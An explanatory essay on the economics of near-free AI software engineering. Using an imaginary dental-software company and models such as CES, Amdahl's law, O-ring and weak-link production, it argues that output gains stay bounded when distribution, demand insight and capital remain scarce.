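# How much automated software engineering is worth when distribution, demand insight and capital stay scarce

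## The question and the economic terms it needs

Automated software engineering is the use of AI systems to design, write, test and maintain computer programs. The first widely used AI coding tools completed lines that a programmer had begun. As of late 2026, AI systems write most of the new code at several leading technology companies, and the cost of producing a working program is falling quickly. Economists and managers disagree about how much this adds to output, because people also have to want the program, hear about it, trust it and pay for it, and the business has to stay solvent until they do. The question is how much output rises when engineering becomes almost free but these other inputs stay scarce.

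An imaginary company sells appointment software to dental clinics. It spends $2 million a year, with $600,000 (30%) going to engineering and $1.4 million to everything else. If its engineering bill fell to nearly zero, its staff could add any feature they could describe, and the company would have nearly $600,000 to spare. It would still need demand insight, which means knowing which problems clinics would pay to be rid of. It would need distribution, which means reaching the clinics and persuading each owner to move patient records out of a system that works tolerably well. And it would need capital, which means money for salaries, servers and advertising in the months before subscriptions come in. A hundred new features might win over some hesitant clinics, but the company shouldn't expect a hundred times as many customers. Rival firms could add the same features just as cheaply.

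### What AI can do in software engineering in late 2026

Near-free engineering is a limiting case in which designing, writing, testing and maintaining software costs almost nothing. It is close enough to current practice to be worth analysing. According to the Gradient Institute, a coding agent reads a written request, edits many files, runs the program, reads the error messages, writes tests, fixes what failed and repeats the cycle until the software works.

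Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that as of May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% a year later and 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported that some leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI had handed over all of their coding to AI.

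Outside the laboratories, the share is lower and harder to measure. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar in which developers estimated that, on average, 42% of their 2025 code was AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted. They estimated from memory, and all of them used AI at work, so the figure is not directly comparable with Google's count.

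A share of code is also a poor guide to how much faster the work goes. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. When the company polled 130 of its research staff in March, their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

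Models can also finish harder tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with the "time horizon", which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. According to figures Anthropic cites, the horizon for software tasks was about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and twelve hours a year after that. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that most jobs are messier, that models do worse on messier tasks, and that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had.

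METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models continued to improve exponentially on some abilities but had weaker results on work that required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful.

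Tests on ordinary office work give similar results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to publish the share of its research and development that AI performs, and Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the first figure.

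Writing code to a clear specification now takes very little human time, though it still uses computing power, and people still have to decide what to specify. Assuming that engineering is nearly free therefore overstates what a firm can have today, but it is useful for setting an upper bound. If the dental company's other inputs stay the same, engineering that is cheap but not free will raise its output by less than free engineering would.

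### Substitutes, complements and cost shares

Two inputs are substitutes when a business can use more of one in place of the other. The dental company could replace some of its advertising with an extra salesperson and reach about as many clinics. Inputs are complements when each raises the value of the other, so more of one is worth less without more of the other. Better software helps a salesperson sell more per hour, and a salesperson makes better software more valuable by selling it to more clinics, but extra features can't replace sales visits.

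Economists measure where a pair of inputs lies between these poles with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm raises its use of one input relative to another when the first becomes 1% cheaper relative to the second. If the price of engineering halves and other prices stay the same, the firm uses 2^σ times as much engineering per unit of other inputs. That is 1.41 times as much if σ is 0.5, twice as much if σ is 1, and four times as much if σ is 2.

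The cost share, written s, is the fraction of total spending that goes to one input. Engineering's share in the dental company starts at 30%, and σ determines how that share changes when the price of engineering halves. With σ at 0.5, the firm buys 1.41 times as much engineering relative to its other inputs, which is too small an increase to offset the lower price, so the share drops to about 23%. With σ at 1, the increase in quantity exactly offsets the lower price and the share stays at 30%. With σ at 2, the share rises to 46%. When σ is below 1, an input's share of the budget shrinks as its price falls, even though the firm uses more of it.

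Computers have historically behaved like an input with σ below 1. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop machine now holds 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. In slides for a talk on the same essay, Jones plots information technology's share of US value added since 1985 and notes that, although computers are everywhere, the rapid fall in their price has outweighed their spread.

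A bottleneck, which Jones calls a weak link, is the input that limits output when the others are plentiful. Its owners earn high returns because everyone needs it and there is no substitute for it. In the dental company, the bottleneck might be the attention of clinic owners.

### The CES production function

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The one that economists use most often for questions of substitution has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES), meaning that σ is the same whatever mix of inputs the firm uses. With two inputs it is

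Y = [ s·E^ρ + (1 − s)·B^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Y is output, E is engineering, and B combines everything else, namely distribution, demand insight and capital. Each is measured relative to its present level, so E, B and Y all equal 1 today. The weight s is then engineering's present share of costs, provided the firm pays each input what it adds at the margin.

Whether output has a ceiling as engineering grows depends on the sign of ρ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and E^ρ shrinks towards zero as engineering grows. The term for everything else stays constant and sets a ceiling on output. When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, and the engineering term and output both grow without limit. The table applies the formula to the dental company, with s at 0.3 and B held at its present level.

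| σ | Engineering × 10 | Engineering × 100 | Unlimited engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.98 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 2.72 | 13.7 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0 the firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. Output equals the smaller of E and B, so extra engineering alone adds nothing. At σ = 1 the formula becomes E^s·B^(1−s), which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function. Each tenfold rise in engineering then doubles output, without limit, but output is zero if either input is missing. When σ is above 1, the firm can produce something even with one input missing. At σ = 2, the company could dismiss its sales staff, stop talking to clinics, spend only on engineering, and keep 9% of its output. With a hundred times the engineering, it would produce nine times its present output with no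 means of reaching a customer. That is hard to believe of a firm that sells to dentists, which is a reason to expect σ between engineering and all other inputs combined to be at or below 1.

The table also shows that the value of unlimited engineering depends heavily on σ, which nobody observes directly. That value is 43% at σ = 0.5 and has no limit at σ = 1. Jones and Christopher Tonetti have used a weak-link model to estimate what unlimited software would add to the whole economy, and any such estimate also depends heavily on σ.

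### Amdahl's law

A simpler bound needs no production function. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation can help only as much as that part's share of the running time allows. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster and the rest does not change, the whole becomes

1 / [ (1 − p) + p/k ]

times faster. If coding is 30% of the work and coding becomes twice as fast, the whole is 1.18 times as fast. If coding becomes infinitely fast, the term p/k disappears and the whole is 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. In *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, the blogger evnm illustrates this with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. A cook who buys ready-cut vegetables gets the chopping down to one minute, and dinner arrives only 23% sooner.

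The 30% is realistic for programming in the narrow sense. Dubach cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain that put writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the software development lifecycle, which gives a maximum speed-up of 1.33 to 1.54. Near-free engineering also covers design and maintenance, so it removes more of the lifecycle. But the lifecycle is only the development side of a business, and the dental company's total work also includes its sales calls.

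Amdahl's formula gives the same 1.43 as the CES function does at σ = 0.5, and with p in place of s the two expressions are identical. Their assumptions differ, however. Amdahl's tasks come in fixed proportions (σ = 0), but time saved on one task can go to the others. For the dental company, that means spending the saved $600,000 on distribution and the other inputs. If $1.4 million bought enough of those inputs for the present level of output, $2 million buys enough for 1.43 times as much. If the money cannot buy more of them, because there are no more good salespeople to hire or clinic owners have no more attention to give, the firm is back in the top row of the table and gains only the $600,000.

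Amdahl's law also assumes that the remaining work takes as long as before, which may be wrong in either direction. AI may speed up reviewing, customer support or market research, in which case 1.43 is too low, or the additional code may slow down the later stages. Anthropic, applying the law to its own organisation, reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code rose. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar review bottleneck across several hundred firms.

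### A higher level or faster growth

Both calculations describe a static gain, a one-time rise in the level of output. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate at which output increases. According to Jones, US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. If the example's 43% gain somehow applied to a whole economy, it would deliver about 18 years of ordinary growth at once, and growth would then continue at 2%. An economy whose growth rate rose from 2% to 3% would take about 37 years to get 43% ahead of its old path, and the gap would keep widening.

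Cheaper software produces a growth effect only if it keeps improving something else year after year. The usual candidate is research, where automation yields new ideas and those ideas yield more automation. Jones simulates this loop together with weak links and finds that growth accelerates, but slowly, because the links that people still supply limit the loop.

### Two opposed intuitions

Many people in the industry expect cheap software to transform output. McKinsey's *AI-powered software development* starts from the premise that companies never had enough engineers to build everything they wanted, which implies that a lot of useful software remains unwritten. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so without AI the work would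 probably not have been done. Anthropic also sees firms of 100 people beginning to match the output of firms ten times their size, since each employee will direct many agents.

Others argue that writing code was never the constraint. The travel-booking company Agoda found that its developers produced measurably more with AI but its projects moved only modestly faster, according to InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven't Sped up Delivery* (2026). Agoda says the bottleneck is specification (deciding what to build) and verification (checking that the result is right).

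Engineering was one scarce input among several, so it is too strong to say that it was never the bottleneck. The essay *The Final Bottleneck* points out that writing a piece of code historically took longer than reviewing it, even if reviews sat in queues. Firms also spent heavily on engineers for decades, and they would have had no reason to pay for more engineering if it had added nothing. Engineering's share of costs is a rough measure of how scarce it was.

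The optimists claim that 100 people could do the work of 1,000. By Amdahl's formula, this is possible only if the tasks AI does not speed up make up no more than a tenth of the original work. A company made up almost entirely of programmers might come close to that, but in the dental company those tasks make up 70% of the work.

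## O-ring production, where the quality of every task multiplies

In O-ring production, the qualities of all tasks multiply, so one failed task ruins the product. A program that loses patient records, for example, is worthless to a dental clinic however many features it has. The CES function and Amdahl's law account for the amount and speed of engineering, respectively, but not its quality.

### Kremer's model

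Michael Kremer's model in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) takes its name from the seals in the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because it launched at a temperature that made its O-rings malfunction. Kremer also gives the examples of clothes with slight flaws, which sell for half price, and a company with excellent design, manufacturing and accounting, which can still fail because of bad marketing.

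A firm in the model has to complete n tasks, and its expected output is

Y = k^α · nB · (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

Here k is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker when there is one unit of capital and nobody makes a mistake. Each q is the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after a worker does that task. A q of 0.95 can mean that the worker always leaves the product 5% short of perfect, or that one time in twenty the worker ruins it. Kremer's firms care only about the average, so they treat the two cases the same. The model also assumes that workers make mistakes independently, and that a firm can't make up for poor quality with quantity, for example by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones.

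Suppose a new version of the dental software takes ten tasks, from interviewing clinics to training their receptionists. With capital held constant, the company gets a share of the maximum value equal to the product of the ten tasks' qualities.

| Quality of the ten tasks | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|
| All at 0.99 | 0.90 |
| All at 0.95 | 0.60 |
| All at 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.50 | 0.46 |
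| Nine at 0.99, one at 0 | 0 |

If nine tasks have a quality of 0.99 and one has 0.50, the average is 0.94, but the product keeps only 0.46 of its full value. Perfecting the nine good tasks would raise that to only 0.50, while bringing the bad one up to 0.99 would raise it to 0.90.

The same arithmetic explains why skilled workers cluster. Improving one task from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.08 to the value of a product whose other nine tasks are at 0.99, but only 0.03 if the other nine are at 0.90. A firm with better workers can therefore pay a good worker more, so people of similar skill end up working together. This also raises total output. A firm of ten 0.99 workers and a firm of ten 0.90 workers produce 1.25 between them, against 1.12 if each firm employs five of each kind. Kremer offers this as one reason why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, and why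 small differences in skill between countries might lead to large differences in income. In the ten-task example, workers who are each 10% better produce 2.6 times as much.

Coding agents interfere with this sorting. If every firm can rent the same agent, engineering quality becomes roughly equal everywhere, and the remaining differences between firms come from the tasks the agent doesn't do.

Kremer also considers tasks done in sequence. The best workers then take the last stages, because a late mistake destroys more finished work. Rembrandt, for example, painted the face and hands after assistants had done the canvas and most of the figure. Launch and sales come late in the life of a software product, so in this model a firm's best people would work there. Near-free engineering weakens the reason for putting them there, because a failed launch would waste work that cost little.

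### The ceiling on perfect engineering

Let q_E be the present quality of a company's engineering and R the product of all its other qualities. Output is then proportional to q_E × R. Quality cannot exceed 1, so perfect engineering makes output proportional to R, and the gain is

R / (q_E × R) = 1 / q_E.

If the dental company's engineering now preserves 80% of the product's potential value, perfect engineering would multiply output by 1.25. The multiplier would be 1.05 if current quality were 0.95, and 2 if it were 0.5. If engineering covers three of the ten tasks, each at 0.95, their joint quality is 0.86, and perfecting all three would multiply output by 1.17.

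Unlike the CES ceilings, this one does not depend on engineering's share of costs. It is highest for firms with poor engineering, but the absolute gain is (1 − q_E) × R, so a firm whose marketing is also bad gains little. Nobody publishes q_E for real companies, but a company whose customers renew their subscriptions year after year probably has a q_E of at least 0.5, so a doubling looks like a generous ceiling for an established business.

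The ceiling applies to one product. Firms in Kremer's model can repeat the process as often as they like. Near-free engineering makes more products cheap to build, but each would need its own demand insight and distribution. The ceiling also holds R constant, which may be too pessimistic if people who used to write code can spend their time on other tasks.

### What the freed time is worth

Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, drop the assumption that the other qualities stay constant. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out their model step by step. One worker has h hours to divide among n tasks. Quality on each task is proportional to the time it gets, a × hours, where a is the worker's productivity. Output is the product of the qualities. Because the tasks are alike, the worker does best with an equal split, which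 gives each task h/n hours and yields an output of

(a·h/n)ⁿ.

The firm can rent a machine that does one task at a fixed quality θ for a rent r. When machines take k of the tasks, the worker spreads the same h hours over the remaining n − k, and output becomes

θᵏ × (a·h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Let m be the machine's quality θ divided by a·h/n, the worker's quality on each task before automation, so that m = 1 means the machine is as good as the worker was. Automating k of the n tasks then multiplies output by mᵏ × (n/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

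If a machine takes over one of four tasks, the worker can spend a third more time on each of the other three. Output then changes by a factor of (4/3)³ × m, or 2.37m, where m is the machine's quality relative to the worker's. Even a machine 43% as good as the worker raises output slightly, before subtracting the machine's rent. Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of the worker's time the "focus" mechanism. The table follows the four-task job through to full automation. Its last column shows how much output the firm would gain if the worker put in 1% more time.

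| Tasks automated | Output | Output at m = 1 | Gain from the latest machine at m = 1 | Value of 1% more of the worker's time at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2.37m | 2.37 | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 4m² | 4 | 1.63 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 4m³ | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 4 | m⁴ | 1 | −3 | 0 |

Suppose that each machine rents for 1.5 times the worker's original output. At m = 1, a manager who considers the tasks one at a time would reject every machine, because the first adds 1.37 and costs 1.5. But the second would add 1.63, because it multiplies output that the first has already raised. Automating one task changes the return to automating the next, so considering each task separately can give the wrong answer.

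Adoption therefore comes in bundles. At this rent, the firm automates nothing while machine quality m is below 1. Once m passes 1, it does best to automate two tasks at once, and automating exactly one is never the best choice. Machines could improve smoothly for years with no visible effect and then take over half the job.

Labor income can also rise. With no machines, 1% more of the worker's time improves all four tasks and raises output by about 4%. With two machines, the same increase improves only two tasks and raises output by about 2%, but output is four times as large, so the worker's time is worth twice as much. Higher pay usually follows, though a firm that can easily replace the worker may keep most of the gain. The idea predates current AI systems. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor's 2015 argument that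 making some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster increases the value of the remaining human steps.

These numbers depend on quality rising in proportion to time, and a salesperson who spends twice as long with one clinic probably does not double the chance of a sale. If quality rose only with the square root of time, one machine in the four-task job would multiply output by 1.54m, so output would fall if the machine were less than 65% as good as the worker. If quality cannot exceed 1, as in Kremer's model, extra time adds little to quality on tasks that are already near perfect.

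The economist Seth Benzell raises another doubt in Empiricrafting's *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*. He points out that if basketball stopped rewarding height, tall players couldn't convert their height into agility. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the worker moves time between tasks, not talent. The examples in Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* are people who already do both kinds of work, such as a lawyer who spends less time reviewing documents and more on strategy. The dental company's engineers may be less versatile, and if they are poor at selling, the time they save will not improve its distribution much.

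### When the last human task goes

When a machine takes the last task, the worker has no other task to spend the freed time on, and labor income from the job falls to zero. In the four-task job at m = 1, the fourth machine would cut output from 4 to 1, since the worker had been giving the last task four times the original attention. The machine would raise output only if m were above 4. But the firm also saves the wage, so it will automate the last task once the wage exceeds the machine's rent plus the value of any lost output.

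Imas points out that this makes the last task the most attractive one to automate. A firm has much more reason to invest $10 million in automating a task when no human work would remain than when nineteen other tasks would still need a person. A reader's comment under the article applied this to white-collar workers: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." Gans is less definite, and writes that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker's contribution may be growing while the firm's alternatives improve.

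In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labor income can collapse near full automation, mainly because few jobs still have a person in them, even if pay in those jobs holds up. Gans and Goldfarb's third result applies to jobs that keep at least one human task, so it offers little reassurance to someone whose whole job is writing code to a specification.

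### Why AI steps pay off in a row

Gans and Goldfarb's tasks have no order, while software work mostly does. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a fixed sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete. A person can do a step by hand, or prompt an AI system and check the result. If several AI steps come one after another, the person can let the whole run go through and check only the end. Demirer and colleagues call such a run a chain. If the final check takes t units of time, and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the expected human time is

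t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

because the person prompts and checks again until an attempt succeeds. The probabilities multiply as in the O-ring model, so each added step makes failure likelier, but it also saves a separate check.

One of their examples has three steps.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI, step by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
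| First | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

When each step is assigned separately, the first two are cheaper by hand and the third is cheaper with AI, for a total cost of 35.4. If AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds only 26% of the time, but each attempt costs just the 4 units of the final check, so the expected total is 15.6. The chain is therefore cheaper even though it has AI do the second step, which a person does much better.

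The order of the steps matters as well as their number. In another example, the workflow has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. When the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI and the work takes 28 units of time. When the two suitable steps are adjacent, the firm chains them and the work takes about 24. AI can also improve for a while without changing the work, then reorganise it abruptly. In a two-step workflow, the firm uses no AI while the model's quality index is below 0.5, uses it only on the easy step from there up to about 0.92, and chains both steps above that. Gans and Goldfarb also get sudden adoption, but theirs comes from the worker reallocating time, while here it comes from the steps being adjacent.

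To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues combined the tasks of US occupations with data on what people use Claude for. The steps people give to AI are next to one another far more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps, those whose neighbors go to AI are more likely to go to AI too, and people use AI on fewer of the steps that suit it when those steps are scattered through a workflow. One weakness is that a language model had to supply the order of the tasks in each occupation, but the clustering also appears in a catalogue of 13,482 business steps whose order practitioners recorded. The data show where people use AI but not how much time it saves, so they support the theory's account of adoption better than its account of productivity.

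Coding agents fit the pattern well because they write, test and fix code in one long run of steps with no person in between. Making that run longer doesn't shorten the conversations with clinics that come before it or the sales visits that come after it.

### Which parts of software multiply

The O-ring formula fits some parts of software much better than others. Security multiplies. If the dental company's system leaks patient records, it may lose every customer, including those who never used the faulty component. The correctness of core functions multiplies as well, because a clinic cannot rely on a calendar that double-books patients, however good the invoices are. Extra features mostly add. If the company has twenty equally valuable features, another one raises the product's value by 5%, and if it fails, customers still have the other twenty. A more realistic formula for the value of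 the product is

V = q_security × q_correctness × q_distribution × (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N),

where v₁ to v_N are the values of its N features. Near-free engineering raises N easily. Its effect on the qualities in front of the bracket is less certain.

Features can also damage those qualities, because each one adds code that might contain a ruinous flaw. Suppose each feature has a 1% chance of introducing one. With N features each worth 1, the product's expected value is N × 0.99ᴺ, which is 16 for twenty features, 37 for a hundred and 27 for two hundred. Beyond about a hundred, each new feature lowers the expected value. The 1% is a harsh assumption, since most real flaws are not ruinous. If AI lowered the chance to 0.1%, the peak would move to about a thousand features, and the company would run out of features dentists want long before that.

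How much AI lowers the risk depends on how the work is checked. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) warns that when the same agents write both the software and its tests, passing the tests is no longer independent evidence that the software is correct. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) says that coding, testing and reviewing agents built on the same model may all miss the same defect. Shared blind spots break Kremer's assumption of independent mistakes and can let more defects through. If 90% of changes are correct and an independent reviewer catches nine in ten of the faulty ones, 99% of the changes that go out are sound. If the reviewer shares the coder's blind spots and catches only half, 95% are. The chance that ten such changes are all sound then drops from 90% to 60%.

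A larger volume of code makes the problem worse. As the review queue grows, the people responsible have more reason to rely on summaries and quick approvals, according to *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, so more engineering could lower the quality of engineering. Remedies include having a different model do the review and planting faults to see whether the tests catch them. *Who Verifies the Builder?* proposes designing the first round of tests from the specification, without access to the code. All of these would still take effort even if writing code took none.

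Distribution is harder to classify. Kremer's remark about marketing puts it among the tasks that multiply, and a product that nobody hears about earns nothing, but firms can sometimes work around a weak task. Benzell and his Empiricrafting co-host, Andrey Fradkin, think O-ring logic provides about 80% of the explanation for an individual worker but only 20–30% for the whole economy, where there is more room to reorganise and substitute. Benzell's example is space travel, which once depended on the shuttle and its seals and now has several kinds of rocket, each with different weak points. Similarly, a dental software company with no sales team could sell through an equipment supplier that already visits clinics, and pay it a commission on each sale.

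## Weak-link production and the value of unlimited software

Weak-link production is a looser version of the O-ring idea and suits a whole economy better. A shortage of one input still holds back the others, but how much depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Economists first used weak-link production to explain why some countries are poor, and later to study what happens when machines become extremely good at part of the work.

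### From poor countries to automated tasks

Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, tried to explain why income per person was more than 50 times higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. In one example, instructions for making socks are of little use to a factory owner who can't import knitting machines, buy thread and spare parts, rely on the electricity supply, or find out who would buy the socks.

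Jones treats Kremer's model as the extreme case, where σ is 0. The 2011 paper instead uses the CES function, which makes output a kind of average of the inputs, and σ determines which kind. The table shows the effect of σ for a firm with 1 unit of sales effort and either 4 units of software or an unlimited amount, with equal weights on the two inputs.

| σ | Kind of average | Output with 4 units of software | Output with unlimited software |
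|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Arithmetic mean | 2.5 | no ceiling |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 2 | no ceiling |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0 | Minimum | 1 | 1 |

The lower the elasticity of substitution, σ, the more the scarcer input limits output. Jones also found that complementarity often mattered less than one might expect, partly because firms substitute where they can.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies the same function to automation. In its model, machines make some goods, people make the rest, and σ between the goods is below 1. As machines improve, the goods they make become cheaper and take a shrinking share of spending, so a growing share goes to whatever people still make. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Farming is the usual example, since its productivity soared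 while its share of GDP fell towards zero. In the model, growth therefore depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year until people do almost none, and labor still earns about two-thirds of GDP.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) build on this model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* and ask how much GDP would rise if productivity on a fixed set of tasks became infinite.

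### Deriving the gain

Divide the economy's tasks into two groups. Let E be the output of the tasks that become infinitely productive and B the output of all the others, and let both equal 1 today. The CES function then gives GDP as

Y = [ s·E^ρ + (1 − s)·B^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

As before, s is the first group's share of total costs, assuming competitive markets. Without that assumption, we couldn't use the formula in practice, because nobody can observe the weights directly.

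When σ is below 1, the E term vanishes as E grows without limit. That leaves

Y = [ (1 − s)·B^ρ ]^(1/ρ) = (1 − s)^(1/ρ) × B.

B is still 1, and 1/ρ equals −σ/(1 − σ), so GDP rises by the factor

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When the cost share s is small, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ). That is about a third of s at σ = 0.25, equal to s at σ = 0.5, and three times s at σ = 0.75.

The GDP gain from unlimited software is finite because software's share of costs shrinks as its quantity grows. Each 1% increase in software raises GDP by 1% multiplied by software's current cost share. If that share starts at 2% and σ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in software reduces it to 0.02%, after which doubling the quantity again adds almost nothing to GDP.

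### Unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti put software's share of US GDP at about 2%. The table shows the percentage rise in GDP from different amounts of software when the output of all other tasks stays the same.

| σ | 10 times as much software | 1,000 times as much | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.75 | 3.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 14.8% | no ceiling |

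In a talk at Stanford in May 2026, Jones used the middle case and said that infinite software would make the country "just 2% richer", which is about one year of ordinary growth. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in software already gives nine-tenths of the maximum gain, so a second tenfold increase would add little.

The gain has no ceiling at σ = 1 because software keeps 2% of spending however cheap it gets, so each doubling of software raises GDP by the same 1.4%. In the formula, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) grows without limit as σ approaches 1. A thousandfold increase in software would raise GDP by about 15%. Doubling GDP would take 50 doublings, or about a quadrillion times as much software, which no economy will ever reach.

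### Automating a third of GDP

Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that can do any task a remote worker does on a computer. Labor earns about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume half of that pays for these cognitive tasks, so s is one-third. Infinite productivity on these tasks would raise GDP by 14% at σ = 0.25 and by 50% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75, GDP would be 3.4 times as large. If the 50% gain came over ten years, it would add about four percentage points to annual growth during that decade only.

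With σ at 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti preferred in March 2026, the formula gives 19%, which they report as 18%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes a later calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, this time counted as half of all inputs, and GDP also rises by 19%. The formula gives that result when σ is 0.2, so assuming a lower σ can completely offset a much larger amount of automation.

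σ has a much larger effect on the gain from automating cognitive work than on the gain from unlimited software. As σ rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the gain from unlimited software grows from negligible to about three years of growth, while the gain from automating cognitive work grows from about seven years of growth to more than sixty.

### Where the freed resources go

These figures hold everything else fixed. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti assume that the set of tasks that benefit doesn't change and that research doesn't speed up. They relax both assumptions when they simulate long-run growth. The derivation also holds the output of the other tasks constant, as if the people and equipment that used to produce software then did nothing.

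Suppose instead that these resources, which account for a share s of all costs, move to the remaining tasks and are as productive there as the resources already in use. Those tasks used to have a share 1 − s of the economy's resources and now have all of them, so B rises by the factor 1/(1 − s). Multiplying this by the earlier gain adds 1 to the exponent, and since σ/(1 − σ) + 1 = 1/(1 − σ), GDP rises by the factor

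(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

Aghion and colleagues have the same exponent in their model, where automation concentrates a fixed number of workers on fewer tasks. The table compares the two versions.

| σ | Software (2%), other tasks fixed | Software, resources move | Cognitive tasks (one-third), other tasks fixed | Cognitive tasks, resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 14% | 72% |
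| 0.5 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 6.2% | 8.4% | 238% | 406% |

The top row matches Amdahl's law. For software, moving the resources multiplies the gain by about 1/σ, which is 2 at σ = 0.5 and 4 at σ = 0.25. So if σ is low, the value of free software depends mainly on whether former software developers find other useful work.

The higher figures are upper limits. Programmers who become nurses or electricians need years of training and may never be as good as the people already doing the job. Some of software's 2% is also profit, or a return on code written long ago, and neither can move to another sector. When AI does cognitive work, it frees only labor, and the freed workers would have to share the existing buildings and machines with everyone else.

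In the long run, however, a richer economy also saves more and builds more capital. Jones explains that in the standard growth model, this multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − α), where α is capital's share of income. If α is one-third, the factor is 1.5, so a 4% gain would become about 6%. The standard model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between capital and labor. If they were stronger complements, the extra gain would be smaller.

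### How large is software's share?

Jones and Tonetti support the round figure of 2% by noting that the publishing industries, which include software companies, produced less than 1.7% of US GDP in 2021. This measure is imperfect. It includes newspaper and book publishers and leaves out the software that banks, hospitals and retailers write for themselves. It also counts the work of salespeople and accountants at software companies, which would still be needed if engineering were free.

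National accountants define software investment as spending on programs that businesses buy for lasting use or write in-house, so it includes the bank's software. It excludes software that households buy, and the price of purchased programs still includes the seller's marketing costs.

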